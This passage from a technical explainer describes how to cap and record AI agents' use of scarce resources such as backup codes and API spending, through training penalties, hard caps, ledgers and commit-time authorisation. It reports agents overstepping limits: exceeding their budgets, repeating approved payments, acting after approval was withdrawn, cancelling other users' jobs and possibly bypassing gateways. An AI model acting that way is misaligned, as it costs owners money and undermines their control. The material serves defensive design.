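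The penalty can also help the model learn. In the training used, a model attempts the same task several times and learns from the differences between its scores. If every attempt fails, an outcome reward alone gives them all the same score and the model learns nothing. But some attempts will have broken fewer rules than others, so the penalty gives them different scores that the model can learn from.

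Li and Shi's rules can depend on the state just before the action, so a developer could write one that applies no penalty while more than two backup codes remain and a large penalty when two or fewer remain. The developer would have to know in advance that the codes matter, whereas the gridworld methods were meant to work without that knowledge.

*RetroAgent* (2026), which trains an agent to plan chemical syntheses, directly penalises the use of a resource. The first 20 calls to a prediction model carry no penalty, and each further call adds a penalty of 0.02, up to a total of 0.3. The agent reaches that maximum at 35 calls, so the 36th adds nothing. This is harmless for a computation that the developer can repeat, but for backup codes the added penalty would disappear just when it should be highest.

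A judge can cover cases that no rule mentions. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses a judge that reviews the whole run, including intermediate tool calls, and can mark down an unsafe step even if the final answer looks fine. To penalise wasting a backup code, the judge would need information on how many codes were left.

Penalising bad examples doesn't always help. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained small models in a simulated office where every tool has a label such as "read" or "destructive". Training on good examples raised one model's task success from 53% to 99%. Adding examples of bad actions to suppress brought no further improvement. This may differ from Li and Shi's result because they penalised what the model itself had just done, not prepared examples. The habit of asking before destructive actions transferred only partly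 to unfamiliar tools, even when the tool descriptions included the labels, so an agent that has learned to ask before deleting a calendar event may still use a backup code without asking.

OpenAI has trained its coding models not to overwrite users' work. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training in which a simulated user made conflicting edits while the model worked, and the model earned a reward for leaving them alone. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the later models to avoid overwriting users' work without extra prompting to be cautious. The largest of these, Sol, scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites and matched it on completing tasks without them. In separate tests of agentic coding, GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely, so protecting users' edits evidently doesn't guarantee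 restraint in general.

The closest descendant of the gridworld penalties works after training. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of attainable utility preservation but replace the Q-values with scores from other language models. Before each action, the system subtracts λ times the total difference between the scores for that action and for a cautious alternative. It then adjusts λ according to

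new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

where α is the rate of harm the owner will accept and η is the size of the adjustment. A harmful action raises λ and a harmless one lowers it. In text-based adventure games, the rate of ethical violations stayed close to the target, and the agent kept most of its reward.

This method removes the need to guess the weight in advance, but it is better suited to frequent, visible mistakes. Overman and Bayati say it is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. With backup codes, every harmless-looking login would lower λ, and by the time the owner noticed the loss, there might be no codes left for a higher λ to protect.

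## Enforcing limits and recording every expenditure

Training can make an agent more careful with a resource it can't replenish, but the agent may still misjudge a situation its training didn't cover. The owner therefore needs limits that hold whatever the agent decides, and a record of where each unit went.

### Where a limit sits

An owner can set a limit in four places. A limit in the prompt is only advisory, and most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested exceeded theirs. The agent program, which runs the model and carries out its tool calls, can refuse to start another step. A gateway, which is a server between the agent and the services it uses, can refuse any request that passes through it. Finally, if the limit is set on the provider's account, the provider can refuse requests from any program that uses the account's keys.

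A limit set in the provider's account covers the most spending, but the provider has little information about what the money was for. OpenAI can tell that a project has spent $600 this month, but not whether the last $100 went on a useful report or an agent stuck in a loop. The agent program can match each call to its task, but it can't count calls made by other programs.

### Alerts and hard caps

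OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a spend alert, which sends a notification while requests continue, from a hard spend limit, at which requests fail. Both start from the same settings page, where the monthly amount doesn't stop requests unless the account holder also turns on "Enforce a hard limit". That may be how dev112's July bill could exceed a $600 limit. In an older forum thread, *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, users complained that OpenAI had turned their monthly cap into an alert without telling them. A limit is worth testing with a very small amount before relying on it.

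A hard limit can cover a whole organization or a single project, and a request may have to stay within both. Giving an agent its own project usually protects the money that other programs need. A separate project would not have helped dev112, because the agent's programs used the live application's key and OpenAI would have charged their calls to the application's project.

Anthropic also rejects requests once an account or workspace reaches the limit its administrator set. The error message shows when access will resume, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. Companies that route their developers' requests through Anthropic's gateway software can cap each developer's spending by day, week or month, according to *Claude apps gateway spend limits*. The gateway enforces the cap using its own cost estimate, which Anthropic says may differ from the provider's bill.

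An agent also has to recognise a hard cap when it reaches one. OpenAI reports a spend limit with error 429, which web services also use when a program sends requests too quickly. Waiting and retrying works when requests were too fast but not when the spend limit has been reached, as OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* warns. The agent program should therefore read the more detailed code that comes with the error and, if it concerns spending, stop and tell the owner. Otherwise the agent may keep retrying or look for another way to pay.

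### Caps on a single session

A monthly limit is too coarse for one unattended job. Anthropic's hosted agent service lets a developer set a hard cap on a single session, unlike the company's task budgets, which only show the model a countdown. The service counts the tokens used by every agent in the session, at list price, toward the cap. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates the cap on an agent told to keep researching a market until its report was complete. With a cap of 10 cents, the agent made 11 tool calls and had written nothing when the session paused at 12 cents. The session went over the cap because the service checks the total only between requests to the model, so the request that crosses the limit still finishes.

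The pause preserves the agent's files and conversation. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent continued where it had stopped and finished the report for $1.83 in total. A developer can't add a budget to a session that started without one, or restore one after removing it. The cap counts only tokens, so it doesn't limit what the agent buys with its tools. When a session reaches its cap, Anthropic can notify another program, which decides whether to raise the cap, but the cap doesn't limit spending if that program always raises it.

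Codex has a similar feature, the rollout budget, which covers the main agent and all the helper agents it starts. rka-oai (2026), in *rollout budget implementation (2/N)*, a description of a change to Codex's code, explains that every agent's use counts against one shared total. The charge for each response is

charge = w₁ × tokens written + w₂ × new tokens read

Both weights were 1 by default in the original version, but rka-oai's example sets w₂ to 0.1 because reading is cheaper than writing. A response that requires reading 10,000 new tokens and writing 1,000 then uses 2,000 units instead of 11,000. A limit of 100,000 units would allow 50 such responses instead of about nine.

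When the budget runs out, Codex lets each agent finish its current response and stops the agent the next time it records that agent's token use, according to rka-oai (2026), *abort turns when rollout budgets expire (token budget 3/3)*. *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) calculates that ten agents writing 2,000 tokens each could exceed the limit by about 20,000 tokens. The article reports that, as of September 2026, Codex added reminders of the remaining amount to the models' context but gave the user no way to look it up, so the person paying for the agents might receive no warning.

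Exceeding a token budget by one request hardly matters, but using one backup code too many could use up the code that the owner was saving for a lost phone. The software must therefore reserve a code before the login, and refuse the login if none is available.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, compared the two approaches in a test with a retry loop and a two-cent cap. Five existing tools, which checked spending afterwards or counted steps instead of money, each overspent in all 30 runs. Khan's program, which set money aside before each call, never overspent. This method requires estimating the cost of each call, and Khan's default estimate was four to six times too high. The excess is returned after the call, but other agents can't use it until then. If estimates were five times the true cost, ten agents making 10-cent calls at the same moment would tie up $5.

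The guarantee also fails when a provider charges for a model's hidden reasoning, because the limit on answer length doesn't cover that reasoning. Backup codes avoid both problems because each successful login uses exactly one.

### Counters that restart at zero

A limit fails if the system loses count of what the agent has used. Docker's software for running agents can cap a session's cost, tokens and working time. According to Docker's *Budget*, the software keeps these counters in memory, so restarting the server resets them to zero, even if the session then continues with its stored conversation and cost history. An agent with a $5 budget could spend $20 if the server restarted three times.

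Codex had a similar problem in June 2026. An automated reviewer of rka-oai's change pointed out that when a user resumed an old session, or forked it (started a new session from a copy), Codex restored the record of earlier use but didn't subtract it from the new budget, so the count started again from zero. rka-oai replied to the reviewer's other comments but left no visible reply to this one, and the change became part of Codex the next day. *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI*, an article about the August version, still lists the zero count in forked sessions as a gap, so OpenAI had apparently not fixed the problem for forked sessions by then. It is unclear whether it has since fixed the problem for either forked or resumed sessions.

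*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that allocates tokens to each step of a task only once and records the allocation permanently, so the agent can't get more by retrying, restarting or changing its name. Tokens for recovering from failures come from a separate pool that never refills. If failures brought new tokens, an attacker who could make a tool fail could run up the bill indefinitely.

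For backup codes, the count has to stay with the list of codes until the owner replaces the list. A count that only survives restarts isn't enough, because the codes outlast every session.

### What to record

A *ledger* is a lasting record, kept outside the agents, of every unit they have reserved, spent or released, and of what is left. It needs nine pieces of information for each stock.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
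|---|---|---|
| Resource | Backup codes for the work account, list of 3 March | A new list may cancel the old one |
| Owner | The account holder | The ledger has to notify a person, not the agent |
| Units left | 5 of 10 | Decides whether an agent can have one |
| Who can refill it | Only the owner, by printing a new list | Sets how early a warning must come |
| Reserve | 2 | The codes that agents may not take |
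| Purpose | Sign in to compile the weekly report | Lets the owner judge whether the use was sensible |
| Reservation | Code 6, for the report agent, Monday 09:00 | Stops another agent from taking the same code |
| Outcome | Used, released or unclear | Shows what happened to the code |
| Time reported | Sent 09:05, opened 12:40 | Shows whether the owner knows |

A reservation only sets one code aside for a particular login, so it is different from the owner's reserve. The ledger should identify codes only by number, and the tool that enters the codes should be the only program that can read them.

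OpenAI's history of banked Codex resets shows why it matters to record the purpose and the agent's identity. Before this history existed, a user complained in *Banked Codex resets disappeared in the new ChatGPT desktop app (Windows)* that they couldn't tell which reset had gone or why, and asked for a list of when each was granted, used and due to expire. The current history includes much of this, but not what triggered each reset. In *Unexpected Automatic Reset Usage in Codex*, another user reported three resets that nobody had asked for. These may have been free group-wide resets, but OpenAI leaves those out of the history, so users can't check there.

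### One code, from reservation to notice

Suppose an agent needs to sign in to compile the weekly report. Five of the ten codes have been used and the owner keeps two in reserve, which leaves three available.

| Time | Event | Used | Pending | Available | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The ledger reserves code 6 for the report agent | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 09:01 | The login tool records that it is about to send code 6, then sends it | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
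| 09:02 | The website fails to answer in time | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 09:04 | The tool sends code 6 again and the website accepts it | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 09:05 | The ledger sends the owner a notice | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 12:40 | The owner opens the notice and the ledger records the time | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The four numbers always add up to ten. Chen and colleagues' gateway applies the same rule to tokens. The tokens spent, those reserved for unfinished calls and those still available must add up to the total allowance.

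At 09:02 nobody knows whether the website received code 6. If the ledger made it available again, another agent might later try a used code. If the agent took code 7 instead, a single login might use up two codes. The ledger therefore keeps code 6 pending, as Chen and colleagues' gateway does with any call whose outcome is unknown.

Trying the same code again is safe because it can work only once. If the website accepts it, the first attempt never took effect. If the website rejects it, the first attempt probably succeeded but the response was lost. The ledger should then mark the code as used, and the agent has to request a reservation for another. A rejection also counts towards the website's limit on failed logins, so the tool should retry only once.

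The entry at 09:01 matters if the computer crashes. A reservation without such an entry can safely expire after a few minutes, because the tool never sent the code. Once the entry exists, the code has to stay pending until someone finds out what happened.

The notice to the owner at 09:05 should include which agent used the code, what for, how many codes are left and how many of those the agents may still use. It requires no decision, so it takes less of the owner's attention than an approval request.

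### Two agents and one code

Suppose two agents need a backup code and only one is left. Both read the ledger before either updates it, so each finds one code and records that none is left. Both then try to use the same code, and the slower agent's login fails. If they were spending money instead, both payments might go through and leave the account overspent.

The error comes from doing the check and the subtraction separately. A database can do both in one indivisible step, which programmers call *atomic*:

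UPDATE stock SET available = available − 1 WHERE name = 'backup codes' AND available > 0

The database carries out one agent's command before the other's. The first command changes the count from one to zero. The second finds no row with a count above zero, so it changes nothing, and the program notifies that agent that no code is available.

Khan found this kind of error in practice. Of the 110 entries in a catalogue of budget problems from public software projects, 11 involved agents that shared or passed on a budget. Khan selected the projects partly because they had such problems, so the figures don't show how common the error is. In a small reproduction, a counter without a lock allowed overspending in all 30 runs, while three alternatives, including an ordinary counter with a lock, never did.

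Khan also used the programming language Rust to write a budget that no program can copy. A developer who tries to give the same budget to two agents gets an error before the program can run. This protects against a forgotten lock only within one running program, so agents on several computers still need a shared database.

### When an agent repeats an authorised action

An atomic reservation prevents two agents from taking the same code, but it doesn't prevent one agent from requesting a second code for the same login. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem. In its example, a user approves one transfer of $500. The software issues a single-use token (here a digital permit, not a fragment of text), and the transfer succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost. The agent asks again, the software issues a new token, and the user pays $1,000 on a single $500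 approval, even though each token was used only once.

The researchers tested models from three families on 282 high-risk actions, pairing each action with four kinds of uncertain outcome and running each pairing three times. Across 10,152 runs, the agents proposed an equivalent action again 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% after a lost confirmation, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. The researchers staged an uncertain outcome in every run, so agents in ordinary use would repeat actions much less often.

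Their solution, CapLease, counts uses of the approval instead of uses of the token:

1. *Issue.* When the user confirms an action, the ledger creates one record for that action and that confirmation, with the number of times the agent may carry it out. If the agent asks again, it gets the same record back.
2. *Prepare.* Just before the action, the ledger marks one of those uses as prepared, in an atomic step, and creates a key for it.
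3. *Commit.* The service carries out the action and returns a receipt with the same key, and the ledger marks the use as complete.

If the receipt doesn't arrive, the agent program tries again with the same key. A service that recognises the key returns the earlier result instead of making a second transfer.

Ordinary single-use tokens let all 4,036 repeated requests go ahead with new tokens, while CapLease blocked every one. CapLease also prevented duplicates in 12,000 tests in which the researchers killed and restarted the software, but only when the receiving service recognised keys. A plain ledger on a server, with the same records and no special token, did just as well, so an owner doesn't need CapLease. The three steps took less than a millisecond on average.

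The software also has to recognise when two differently worded requests mean the same thing. In a test with 324 equivalent pairs, it missed 13.9% at first and 0.9% after the researchers added rules for each tool. Explaining a refusal also helps agents. On 100 tasks that included an attack, they safely completed nine when given only a refusal, 37 with structured feedback, and 55 when they used the reason for the refusal to make a new plan.

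Websites don't generally accept such a key with a login. A backup code provides part of the same protection, because retrying the same code can't produce a second login. The ledger also has to block the release of code 7 until the result of code 6 is clear.

### Permission at the moment of use

An approval can be out of date by the time an agent acts on it. Suppose the owner allows an agent to sign in with a code as long as more than two are left. The agent checks at 09:00 and finds three. At 09:01 the owner, who has just lost the phone, uses one of them. At 09:02 the agent, relying on its earlier check, signs in with one of the remaining two, which breaks the owner's rule.

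Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes *commit-time authorisation*, in which the software checks the approval again in the same atomic step that makes the change. For the login, it would check that

- the owner's approval is still in force
- the facts it depended on, such as the number of codes left, are still true
- any steps that had to come first are complete
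- the request is for the account and purpose that the owner approved
- nobody has cancelled the task or replaced the agent.

All five answers must concern the same approval. Otherwise the software might combine an old approval that nobody withdrew with the current code count from a newer approval that the owner withdrew.

When one service holds the approval and another makes the change, the approval service issues a reservation that works once and soon expires. The other service uses up the reservation in the same step as the change.

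Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about approvals in three agent products. In 12, the approval didn't cover what the agent did. In the other five, it remained valid after something it depended on had changed. Santos-Grueiro also tested five models whose instructions stated the rule. When nobody told them about a change, all five mostly completed their tasks with unauthorised actions, even when they could have looked up the change. Timely notices prevented nearly all of these actions for the GPT and Claude models, but fewer for Qwen and Gemma.

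In a set of programming tasks, agents tried 12 times to publish code after the owner had withdrawn approval. An ordinary version check let all 12 attempts through, while the commit-time check blocked them all. In 11 of the blocked cases, the agent then published to a test area for which it had separate permission. The instructions had named the test area as a fallback, so an owner who wants agents to accept refusals should probably name a fallback too.

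The website that receives a backup code won't check the owner's ledger, so the login tool has to check it just before sending the code. This shortens the gap between check and use from minutes to a fraction of a second but doesn't close it.

Bowers, Bauer and colleagues (2007), in *Consumable Credentials in Logic-Based Access-Control Systems*, built the idea of a limited permission into the logic itself. In the systems they worked on, software grants a request only if it comes with a proof that the request follows from signed permissions. Ordinary logic allows a proof to use the same permission any number of times. Bowers and colleagues used linear logic, in which using an assumption removes it. The rule

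code ⊸ login

turns one code into one login and leaves no code behind, so two logins require two codes. Because anyone can copy a signed file, a separate service has to keep track of which permissions are gone. The system also avoids using up a permission for nothing when a request needs several and one of them is unavailable. An agent that needs both a backup code and a payment approval, for example, shouldn't use the code before it knows that it can get the approval.

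Strict linear logic requires every assumption to be used exactly once. Khan's budget follows affine logic, a looser version that allows units to remain unused. This suits backup codes better, since the owner would be happy for the agent to leave some unused.

### Which agent should get the unit

A ledger like this gives the last code to whichever agent asks first, even if another needs it more. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested how well agents share a stock when each acts for a different person. In 25 scenarios, four to 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of jobs, and the agents shared one overnight budget of API tokens that was too small to finish every job. The score was the value of the completed jobs as a share of the highest value possible.

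| Who manages the budget | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 64% | 32% |
| Separate agents that can exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| Separate agents that can't | 7% | 2% |

In larger teams, many agents did nothing. The share of Sonnet agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Low scores in larger teams were also associated with spending tokens on jobs that never finished. A ledger could record all of those tokens correctly without improving the result.

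GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Letting agents cancel each other's reservations might therefore raise the total value of a shared stock, but that would not help a user who lost a code they needed. If a ledger allows these cancellations, it should also notify the person who loses the reservation.

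Adding an agent to direct the others improved the Claude teams at every size. When this lead was told to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. In a related test, four agents competed to get software fixes merged before a deadline. Opus agents that knew the release manager's order of priority did about as well without a lead as with one.

The owner of a few backup codes can write a similar order of priority into the ledger. For a larger stock, software could publish the current shadow price, and agents would request a unit only for a task worth more than that. Paliskara and colleagues didn't test a published price, but in their simulated clinic, where agents shared written patient notes, agents did at least as well without exchanging messages as with it for four of the five models. A shared record may therefore replace some of the conversation, at least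 when agents use it to explain what they are doing.

### When to warn the owner

A warning has to arrive while the owner can still do something about it. The ledger should send one when

units left ≤ reserve + likely use before the refill

The time before the refill includes both the days until the owner reads the message and the time needed to get new units. "Likely use" should be a figure that actual use will rarely exceed, because agents tend to underestimate what they need.

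Suppose an agent needs a code about once a week, at irregular intervals, and the owner may take two weeks to respond. The agent will need two codes on average in those two weeks, but if the logins occur at random, there is a 1.7% chance it will need more than five. With a reserve of two, the ledger should therefore warn the owner when seven codes are left, after the agent has used only three.

A warning at three codes, as in SIL's software, would leave the agent one code to use before it reached the reserve, and it has a 59% chance of needing more than one in two weeks. But if the owner always prints a new list within a day, the chance of needing more than one before then is below 1%, and a warning at three is early enough.

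A monthly quota refills by itself, so the ledger should compare the date it will run out with the date it resets. If an agent uses 100 of its 1,000 searches a day, the ledger can show within a few days that they will run out on the tenth. An alert at 80% would come at the end of the eighth day, with two days' searches left and most of the month to go. OpenAI similarly recommends setting spending alerts at thresholds that leave time to investigate or reduce usage.

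An account needs a hard cap if the money left after an alert can run out before a person is likely to respond. The accounting agent that retried a corrupted entry spent about $14 a second. With a $5,000 budget and an alert at 80%, the $1,000 left after the alert would have lasted 72 seconds.

The warning also has to reach the owner by a route the agent doesn't manage, because an agent that sorts the owner's email could file the warning under "account notices". The ledger should repeat the warning until the owner confirms it, and stop issuing codes if no confirmation comes before the agent reaches the reserve.

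### Testing the controls against the incidents

The table shows how each control would have dealt with the main causes of the earlier incidents. The last column covers programs that an agent writes and starts, like the ones in dev112's case.

| Control | Access taken as permission | Endless retries | Wrong units | Oversized servers | Programs the agent starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the prompt | May help if it bans paid calls | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
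| Alert | May limit the loss | Too late | Too late | Too late if billing lags by a day | May limit the loss |
| Session budget in the agent program | No, if the agent pays another way | Limits the agent's tokens, not other fees | No | No | No |
| Gateway that holds every key | Yes | Yes, with a cap on calls | Yes, with a cap per payment | Yes, with a cap per purchase | Yes |
| Provider's hard cap | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | No, a blockchain has none | Limits the loss where available | Limits the loss |
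| Ledger with reservations | Only if paying requires a reservation | Yes, if each retry requires one | Yes, if some of the balance is in reserve | Yes, if each purchase requires one | Only if they can't pay without it |
| Commit-time authorisation | Yes, if the request passes through it | Yes, if the approval works once | Yes, if the approval names the amount | Yes, if the approval names the size | Only if their requests pass through it |

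A session budget does worst in the last column. Codex's rollout budget, for example, would have missed all the requests from dev112's programs, because it counts only the responses that Codex's own agents receive. Docker similarly warns that its budgets don't cover agents that run in an external program. A program could also start a new agent session with a new budget.

The gateway does best, but only if it holds every key. Chen and colleagues assume that the agent can't bypass their gateway, and their guarantee doesn't cover cases where it does. In dev112's case, a second key in a configuration file would have been enough to bypass it. An owner should therefore search the computer for keys the agent could read before relying on a gateway. Where that isn't practical, the provider's hard cap at least limits the loss.

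For Lobstar Wilde, the useful control is approval of a specific amount, provided that someone other than the bot calculates that amount. If the bot had requested approval to send 52 million tokens and received it automatically, the transfer would have passed the check made when the tokens were sent.

### What a ledger cannot see

A ledger contains only what programs and people report to it. If the owner signs in with a code from the printed list, or an agent uses one it copied into its notes, the ledger will show more unused codes than remain. If someone generates a new list, every code in the old entry may no longer work. The ledger's numbers will still add up to ten, so someone has to compare them with the account itself to find the error, for example by checking its security page whenever the owner signs in.

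Recorded dollar amounts can be wrong in the same way. If a model has no listed price, Docker shows a warning but counts its use as $0 towards the dollar limit. Khan's program relies on the provider to report usage correctly, and public bug reports describe missing usage figures. The monthly bill is still needed to check the recorded amounts.

The ledger also depends on correct labels. When Xu and colleagues put read-only labels on tools that make changes, 97% of 9,584 test cases ended in an unsafe action. A tool that enters a backup code but is labeled "fill in a form" would never trigger a reservation.

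Even a complete entry doesn't show whether the use was worthwhile. The agent writes the purpose itself, and could write "sign in for the weekly report" whether the owner was asleep or sitting next to the phone. An owner who reads the entries may notice that nine out of ten logins could have waited for approval by phone, but the software can't detect this unless someone also records the alternatives.
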